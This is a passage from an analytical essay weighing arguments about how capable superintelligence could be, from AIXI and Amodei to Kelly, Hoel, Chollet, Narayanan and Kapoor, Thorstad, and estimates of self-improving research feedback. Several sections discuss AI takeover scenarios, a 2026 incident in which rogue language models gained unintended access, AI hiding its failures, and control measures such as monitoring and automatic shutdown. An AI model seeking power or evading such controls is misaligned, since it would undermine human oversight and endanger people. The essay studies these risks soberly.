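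Exploring can go badly when a choice can't be undone. An agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to a lifetime of reward and the right door to nothing, and in another, equally simple world, the doors are swapped. Without evidence about which world it is in, the agent ends up with nothing in one of them, whichever door it picks. AIXI's guarantee covers only its average performance over all worlds, and in the world where it picks the wrong door, an agent that happened to pick the other would beat it. Specialised systems can beat AIXI too, but it is certain to overtake them eventually as the set of tasks grows broader.

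Nobody could build AIXI either. Setting the weights exactly would require computing what every program eventually produces, and no general method can determine whether a program that has run for a trillion steps without producing anything ever will. Approximations exist, and they improve with more computing, but the amount that crude ones need grows very quickly. There are twice as many 101-bit strings as 100-bit strings, so considering worlds that are one bit more complex roughly doubles the work. Any real superintelligence would fall short of AIXI, and nobody knows by how much.

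In the original theory, AIXI also can't account for two possible limits on its power, being unplugged and facing a rival of its own kind. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report that an extension published in 2025 deals with both problems.

### What else a task needs

AIXI's limits apply to an agent with unlimited computing power, so we can infer little from them about what a real system could do in ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests a more practical approach in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the critical account of Kurzweil with the same title). He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can do anything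 a person could do remotely. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what this country would achieve. In one, it solves every scientific and practical problem within days. In the other, it adds almost nothing, because data is scarce and society is slow. To find where the truth lies between them, he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input when everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask the same about the marginal returns to intelligence, including how much being smarter would help with a given task, how soon, and what else the task needs.

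Amodei's list of other limiting factors, which overlaps with DeepMind's, includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws. DeepMind's list omits the human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. These differ from the other factors because an AI could choose whether to respect them. Amodei expects a well-behaved AI to do so, but an AI that didn't share our values might break them.

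A simple formula for two inputs that need each other shows how returns can run out:

Y = 2/(1/I + 1/P)

Here Y is output, I is intelligence and P stands for everything else, such as laboratories, data and permits. If I and P both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times the intelligence raises output to about 1.8, and a million times raises it to just under 2. Output never passes 2 while P stays at 1, however intelligent the machines become. The ceiling rises to 4 if they also find a way to double P.

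Amodei also argues that intelligence can increase P over time. For instance, researchers might invent a test on cells that replaces one on live animals, or make clinical trials cheaper. He expects other needs to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them, although physical laws stay fixed.

| | Inventing new tools for biology | Choosing between theories in particle physics |
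|---|---|---|
| What is scarce now | On Amodei's view, talented and creative researchers | Data from particle accelerators |
| What more intelligence adds at once | Perhaps ten times as many major discoveries | Little, because physicists already have more theories than they can test |
| What it could work around later | Some slow animal and human experiments | The time it takes to build a bigger accelerator |
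| What remains | Cells grow at their own speed, and some experiments must wait for others | Someone still has to build the machine and run it |

The biology column depends on the claim that a shortage of talent holds biology back. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He points out that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. He also argues that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and that successful projects are often cheap ones that few people believed in.

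This evidence is reasonable but anecdotal, and Amodei's main example is weaker than it looks. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind today's best-known gene-editing tool, and took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. But in 1987 they had found only unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005, researchers matched the stretches between the repeats to the DNA of viruses, using databases that had been tiny in 1987, and proposed that the repeats belonged to an immune system. So part of the delay came from a lack of data, which is another item on Amodei's list.

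Amodei forecasts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to getting 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, while a huge number of projects run side by side.

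He lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the likely results. His evidence is that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and that some turtles live for 200 years. He acknowledges that most of the past gain came from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. He also notes that a study of ten years or less couldn't confirm the doubling, so we might achieve it without knowing. His forecast is much more confident than DeepMind's caveat about ageing would support.

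Amodei is less confident that AI could make poor countries rich. Economies are complex, and better plans would still have to overcome corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust the advice. He hopes for 20% annual growth in the developing world but calls this a dream scenario. Taking power also means dealing with institutions and with people who refuse to cooperate, so economic development may be a better guide than gene editing to how easily a superintelligence could do it.

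### What Amodei says in 2026

Nobody can check the biology forecast yet, because its 5-to-10-year period starts only when powerful AI arrives. In 2024, Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be as little as one or two years away. His earliest date has therefore slipped a little, but he also sees "a very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive within the next few years.

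Amodei's view of self-improvement has become more urgent. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. In January 2026, he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next systems, and that one generation might build the next on its own within one or two years. By the middle of that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described AI as writing most of the code at major AI companies. These later statements don't contradict the footnote, in which he allowed that AI could get smarter quickly and claimed only that the need for things other than intelligence would limit its effect on the rest of science. However, the statements come from the head of a company that sells AI, and they describe progress in software,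 where experiments are unusually quick.

Amodei's view of what such systems could do to us has changed more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. He writes that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. He anticipates the objection that software has no body, and answers that it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the design of new robots. He adds that plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met.

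Both essays could be right. The limits in the first make it hard to cure every disease in a year, but a takeover might not require any new science that depends on slow experiments. It would depend on outmanoeuvring people, who face the same limits. Someone can therefore believe strongly in those limits and still strongly fear AI, as Amodei does, although he rejects the claim that AI will inevitably turn against us.

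### Objections from both sides

People who expect more from superintelligence object that the limits lie too high to matter, and in some cases they are clearly right. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain's 20 watts could therefore power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or several hundred thousand for each of the 20 million billion calculations a second that Kurzweil attributes to it. Genewein and colleagues themselves write that the fundamental limits may leave "quite some slack" above what real systems achieve. Ord also points out that explosive growth could stop sooner than ordinary exponential growth without stopping at a lower level.

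A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei appears to assume the world will have a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and perhaps 100 times faster, for 5 to 10 years. The commenter sees no argument for progress to stop there. A reply quotes Amodei's footnote about diminishing returns, which only partly answers the objection. The footnote explains why much smarter machines might not do science much faster, but not why machines would stay near the level of the best humans. If they don't, they might find ways around the other limits sooner than Amodei predicts.

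The objection is weaker against the limits set by real time, ignorance and physical manipulation, because these already slow down the best human scientists. A smarter machine would choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but how many fewer depends on the field.

Critics who expect less from superintelligence object instead that the view treats intelligence as one quantity. Asking about the returns to more intelligence assumes that there is a single thing to have more of. In another footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei acknowledges that some researchers see intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, and leaves that debate "for another time". DeepMind's report also relies on a single score, though it says that two systems with similar scores may be good at very different things. It describes AI that generates hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, but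 says that today's models have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

Some abilities might not improve at all with more computing. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, has proposed that systems that learn mainly from human writing may face an "abstraction barrier" and be unable to form new basic concepts from raw data. To illustrate, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has tested this hypothesis at that scale. Even if it is true, large groups of AI systems might still outperform large groups of people.

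Amodei's question still makes sense if one asks it about each ability separately, for example about the returns to better mathematics, planning or persuasion. His forecast is harder to defend this way because it requires a system that invents like a Nobel Prize winner and can also run a laboratory, direct human staff and work reliably for weeks. Progress in inventing doesn't guarantee progress in the other abilities.

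## The view that intelligence gives no such power

Some writers think Amodei and the DeepMind researchers go too far in expecting superintelligence to be enormously capable, even within certain limits. A few deny that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have far more of than we do. Others accept that machines will keep getting more capable, but deny that capability alone gives anyone power. These arguments don't rely on doubts about sustained self-improvement, such as the philosopher David Thorstad's, so they could hold even if AI progress accelerated.

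### One scale or many

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer who helped found *Wired* magazine, argues against ranking intelligence on a single scale. Bostrom's book draws intelligence as a line from small animals up to geniuses, and readers can easily imagine the line continuing. Kelly thinks this repeats the old mistake of picturing evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so none is on a higher rung.

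No one has a test that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly expects engineers to create hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things and worse at others. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

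The best reply comes from *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog. The post accepts that intelligence may consist of many skills, but points out that playing center field in baseball does too. Every major league center fielder runs, throws and hits far better than the post's author, so they are all better center fielders than he is. In general, one mind is more capable than another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. This rule can't rank a squirrel against a person, but it can rank some pairs, and a machine that beat us at every skill would be smarter than us in a clear sense.

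A commenter on the post objects that we know which skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair, and the longer the list, the more likely people are to keep the lead in something. But that may not help much, because a conflict is won by whoever is better at the skills that decide it. Kelly observes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Machines still transformed warfare, and armies that had them usually beat armies that didn't.

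Kelly also argues that no mind can be good at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The language models of 2025 and 2026 have weakened this claim considerably. A single model can translate, write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, often better than earlier narrow programs could. But the models' abilities are very uneven, which confirms part of Kelly's view.

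Kelly was less successful with an argument about materials. Any computer can in principle run any program, but he points out that this ignores how long the program takes, and he claims that only something like living tissue could produce very humanlike thought at a useful speed. Language models now hold humanlike conversations on silicon, faster than most people can type. Their internal workings may still be quite alien, as he predicted, but that doesn't limit what they can do.

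Kelly's claim that AI isn't improving exponentially fits badly with his argument that intelligence has no single scale. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential improvement, Kurzweil replied that AI improves level by level, with each new level requiring exponentially more computation. Kelly saw this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But without a single scale, there is no fact about whether intelligence rises in levels or doublings. Kelly admits he could be wrong about all of this. He puts the chance of a singularity above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't dictate policy.

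### What a no-free-lunch theorem proves

In a July 2017 essay, now on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that most of Kelly's objections follow from one idea. He contrasts two pictures of intelligence. The "deistic" picture treats intelligence as a dial that someone could keep turning up until the result was practically omniscient. In the "evolutionary" picture, which he prefers, every mind is adapted to a small region of the space of possible problems, and being better in one region means being worse in another.

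Hoel supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These concern methods of searching for a good solution among a finite number of options. For any two methods, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a possible problem, which assigns a value to every option. Each method has tried m different options, d is the list of values it found, and P is the probability of finding that list. The sum includes every possible problem with equal weight. The equation means that, averaged over all possible problems, every method gets the same results, so no search strategy does better than picking options at random.

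The same is true of prediction. Suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which gives eight possible records. A forecaster sees the first two days and has to predict the third. Any first two days can be followed by a wet day or a dry one, so any prediction is right in exactly one of those two records. Every forecasting rule, including "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday", is therefore right in four of the eight records.

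The tie depends on counting all eight records equally, but real weather tends to stay the same from one day to the next. If each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, predicting "the same as yesterday" is right 80% of the time and predicting "the opposite of yesterday" only 20%. Our world is full of such regularities, while the vast majority of the problems in the theorem have no pattern at all. A machine could therefore be much better than us at the problems that actually arise and do worse only on ones that never occur.

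Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also avoids the tie, because it gives simple worlds more weight. If the theorem applied directly to real minds, it would rule out differences in ability that we can observe. A reader points out in a comment under Hoel's essay that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem.

Hoel concedes that the theorem's assumptions limit what it can show. He relies instead on a looser "no free lunch principle", which he thinks applies throughout biology and engineering. He imagines a superorganism that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to multiply faster than bacteria, endure more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but nobody could build it, and he thinks the same is true of superintelligence.

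Trade-offs of this kind are real, but they apply fully only to a design that is as good as it can be. A modern car accelerates faster, uses less fuel and protects its passengers better in a crash than an ordinary car from 1970, because the older design left room to improve all three at once. The reader who mentioned lizards makes the same point about minds, and adds that software could change its own structure to suit each new task.

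Kelly argues that intelligence must have a limit, since every other physical quantity seems to have one, and asks why humans couldn't already be at it. One of Hoel's readers compares this to arguing that no machine can be faster than a human because nothing can exceed the speed of light. We learn very little from the existence of a limit unless we know where it is. Hoel similarly sets too high a standard when he doubts that any one system could perform every function perfectly, since a superintelligence would only have to perform them better than people.

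Hoel used the AI of his day as evidence. He described an experiment by the computer scientist Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. He also thought that specialised programs would always beat general ones. In a later note on the essay, he acknowledges that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and says he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime. He still considers true superintelligence impossible. Recent systems don't settle whether he is right, but much of his evidence no longer holds.

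### Minds, bodies and civilisation

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, argues against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay that circulates as both *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. According to the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In this view, most human intelligence is in our civilisation rather than in our heads, and our surroundings limit what we achieve more than our brains do. A better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more.

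He asks what would happen to a human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. It would probably not survive long, because a human brain is suited to a human body. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he says it has built-in expectations of hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a moving head. On this view, intelligence is always specialized for a particular way of life.

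Yudkowsky answered within weeks, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had said that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. This reply is incomplete, because Chollet would attribute most of the difference between us and chimpanzees to civilisation, and the historical evidence gives him considerable support.

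Yudkowsky's other example is a stronger objection to Chollet's argument. Programs had recently become much better at the board game Go, very quickly, without anything he would call self-improvement. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, so its surroundings don't hold it back. The same should be true of any task that a computer can simulate well, such as much of mathematics and programming. Chollet's bottleneck still applies wherever a mind has to wait for results from the outside world.

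Language models have weakened his argument about bodies, because they became good at a very wide range of tasks by learning from text, without hands or eyes. The refutation is incomplete, since people with bodies wrote the text, and the models may have absorbed human expectations from it. His argument about civilisation has held up better, because the models depend on the human culture they learned from, though it isn't clear that this dependence makes them less dangerous.

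In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so one system can still score higher than another. He also repeated his case against an intelligence explosion on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### When more reasoning stops helping

A machine could reason far better than us and still gain little if the available information doesn't contain the answers. Heylighen argues that extra computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. But most important decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems and societies, where chance and missing information limit what anyone can work out. In his example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no amount of intelligence could use them to predict who will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody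 has the necessary data.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster could avoid. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who picks that candidate will be wrong 30% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting geopolitical events, so they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

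The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing pushed them toward the best possible forecasting scores, so it would be odd if they had reached the maximum. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with good data and tools, including tools that AI helps to develop, rather than unaided brains. This answer makes the prediction more plausible but less informative. If forecasters rely on AI tools and then tie with an AI, the tie may reflect the quality of the tools more than the forecasters' ability.

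Their prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. They discuss tests in which a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, and point out that people often donate willingly. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at raising donations without disproving the prediction. But an AI that needed people's help might not need that kind of persuasion. It could pay them, or lie about what the work was for.

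Heylighen's argument has a gap, because the well-structured problems on which he expects computing power to help include programming, and therefore much of hacking, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. Diminishing returns also affect everyone, so a small advantage can still be useful. If nobody can forecast a market well, a trader who forecasts it slightly better than the others can profit at their expense.

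Heylighen's second argument is that an agent might have too many things to consider. A chess game with about 30 choices on each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, and real life has no fixed list of moves. A machine that tried to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would have to consider even termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and would never finish. He says language models escape this problem because they have learned from people what is relevant, and that a machine obsessed with one goal would lose this advantage. But chess programs pursue a single goal and manage with a partial search, which suggests that such a machine could escape the problem too.

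Heylighen cites 2026 work by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents still did much worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. This supports his distinction between closed and open problems. However, Narayanan and Kapoor, in a list of their essays, describe the result as early evidence from two case studies, so it is a weak basis for predicting what the next generation of agents will do.

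### Who holds the power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that its effects depend on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Their example is that modern humans can change the planet's climate because of knowledge and technology, not better brains. They infer that we should compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

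Chess is an awkward case for them because, as they acknowledge, a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its suggestions. They attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to be similar. If many turn out to be, "people with AI" will mean AI making the decisions and people approving them. The comparison also assumes that the AI is on the people's side. People facing a hostile system would need other systems they could trust.

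Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses a similar separation as a formula. It scores an agent's intelligence I, knowledge K and control C from 0 to 1, where control means the actions that the agent is able and permitted to take:

impact = IKC + KC + C

The terms stand for what an agent can achieve through new discoveries, through known procedures and through access alone. Every term contains control (C), so an agent with none has no impact, however intelligent it is. If control stays at 0.1, raising both intelligence and knowledge from 0 to 1 raises impact only from 0.1 to 0.3.

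Luuk offers this as a schematic model, and it leaves out the main dispute, which is whether intelligence can be used to gain control. The model counts hacking and coercion as increases in C. If an AI raised C from 0.1 to 1 by hacking, the formula would attribute the increase in impact to control, even if a less intelligent system could not have done the hacking.

In Luuk's simulations, agents choose which hypotheses to test. An agent picks the best available one with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

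β + (1 − β)r

An agent with a β of 0.9 makes progress at most about nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. Its advantage is close to that limit when r, the share of hypotheses that are productive, is near zero, but only about 1.7 times when half are productive. In one digital scenario, the measured advantage was 8.6 times, and it fell to 2.8 times when some discoveries also needed slow outside approval.

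The approval result is a good reason to put human checks in front of dangerous actions. The cap of nine times is much less informative, because it follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Even the most intelligent agent in the model can only choose well from a list. It can't design one experiment that tests twenty hypotheses or persuade anyone to skip the approval. Luuk also warns that these limits are weaker in purely digital domains.

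Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They think requiring a person to approve every action would usually fail, because the person would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer methods from other engineering fields, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit. They expect business incentives to help. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came to lead in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

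Those companies' failures were visible, though, and regulators could respond to each one. A system trying to gain power would have reason to hide its failures until it was too late to respond. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without first giving it the right values doesn't seem "particularly hard". The 2026 hack of Hugging Face counts against that, since rogue language models gained access that nobody meant to give them. It doesn't refute the broader view, because the models didn't keep control of anything important, and better barriers might have stopped them.

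Other critics object to the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is like electricity or the internet. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they would do once machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the 2025 essay that more and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people could keep those jobs if machines did them better.

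This view already assumes that models will become more capable, so more capable models are little evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the view, nor should a disappointing release win it supporters. They also reject the idea that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think an AI can't remove external obstacles by redesigning itself. Evidence would count against their view if it showed that AI systems can gain and keep power despite people's resistance, or that companies and governments hand power to them faster than safeguards improve. The essay excludes military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. This is a serious omission in an argument about power, because armed forces could give AI control of weapons, and their rivals give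 them a reason to do so quickly.

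## Whether AI progress can feed on itself, and for how long

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about who holds power after AI improves, so it doesn't depend on how fast that happens. An intelligence explosion, however, would require AI progress to feed on itself for long enough to matter. Both sides used to argue mainly from analogies. Economists have begun to measure this feedback, and AI companies have published figures about their own research, though most of these numbers are rough.

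### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence. He attacks the growth that others expect to follow, in which the intelligence of self-improving systems keeps accelerating until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's. He gives five reasons to doubt it:

- So unusual a claim needs unusually strong evidence.
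- Good ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into shortages of energy and money, and eventually into the laws of physics.
- Huge increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance.

The demand for strong evidence is fair, especially for the boldest models. In one model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. More recent writers claim less. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. If such an acceleration ran for two years and then stopped, they would be right, and Thorstad could still be right too.

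His argument about bottlenecks also depends on how much growth counts as an explosion. He points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps but not the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. That is very little if the goal is a mind orders of magnitude above ours, but if AI research went ten times faster, ten years of progress would take one year.

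On computing power, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially over time, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

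This is good evidence against treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, but it is less informative about feedback, which depends on how much each further gain in performance adds to research. If every extra point on some test made a laboratory 20% more productive, a linear rise in scores would mean exponential growth in its productivity.

Thorstad also objects to one argument for an explosion, Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. He argues that it looks at only one moment, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer.

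Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the next improvement is. He lists reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For example, developers could improve a system trained on a small database by giving it the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue.

Events have partly supported him. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly made up for this by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. Nobody knows how well this will work in fields where feedback is slow or unreliable.

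### Harder ideas, more researchers

The claim that ideas get harder to find has the most data behind it. Much of the data comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors measured research productivity in several industries. As Thorstad reports, they found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years took roughly eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity has fallen even more in drug development. Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

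Thorstad thinks AI researchers would also run out of easy discoveries, because this is "a feature of problems, not agents". He is right, but harder ideas don't necessarily stop a feedback loop. Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind chips grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips could do all the research themselves, one doubling of the count would supply enough extra effort for about five more, and growth would be explosive.

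Real chips can't do that. Some of the research money went on equipment, and every new generation needs factories that take years to build. Moore's Law is also coming to an end, which supports Thorstad's broader point that past returns need not last. But the example shows that feedback can be very strong even when research productivity falls steeply. What matters is whether research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder.

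According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They calculate that if AI did all of its own research, the automated workforce would grow that much in months or years, even at today's rate of efficiency gains. The workforce would also start out large, because one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's.

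### Estimates of the return to research

Economists express the balance between effort and difficulty as a ratio, the λ/β version of r from the growth models. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if the ratio is above 1.

Researchers estimate it by dividing the past growth of efficiency by the past growth of research effort. In Tadepalli's version, software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is 1.33 doublings, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07.

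Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought gives one of the best-known estimates, a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli compares it with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | None listed | 1 to 4 |
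| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Small differences in the ratio have large effects. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

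Efficiency is hard to measure. One study of 231 language models found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The remaining gain was only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. If only this remaining gain counts, the ratio falls to about 0.1.

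Which figure to use matters because a purely software explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. If most new ideas help only in ever larger training runs, usable ideas would soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that Gundlach's result could also mean that developers found ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different ones.

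Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting only staff may overstate how much researchers contributed to progress, because the chips used for experiments have multiplied too. Cunningham and colleagues include both, and put the growth of efficiency, staff and experimental computing at about threefold a year each, which makes the ratio exactly 1. They partly assumed these round numbers, so we can't tell from the result which side of the threshold we are on.

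### Experiments need chips

A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it likes, but each copy needs chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

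How serious this is depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing as the relative prices of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. One of their models implies that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. The other, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest models, implies that companies need both in nearly fixed proportions. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to decide between the two models, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

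The central dispute is whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these methods. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and researchers may have to train the large one to find out.

AI could also bring in money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not. They expect this kind of acceleration to be slower because it requires building data centres, which people can refuse to have. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

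### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli published the newest estimate in late October 2026. It quantifies his two conditions for an explosion, which are that the return on efficiency (making AI cheaper to run) and the return on capability (increasing the number of research tasks AI can do) both exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing. He then infers from how long METR's tasks take skilled people that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.

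The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. So new abilities seem to be arriving fast enough, while the fall in running costs is close to the threshold of 1. When he ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them.

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. The growth of efficiency affects it far more than any other input. None of the simulations exploded in the fifth where efficiency grew most slowly, compared with 85% in the fifth where it grew fastest.

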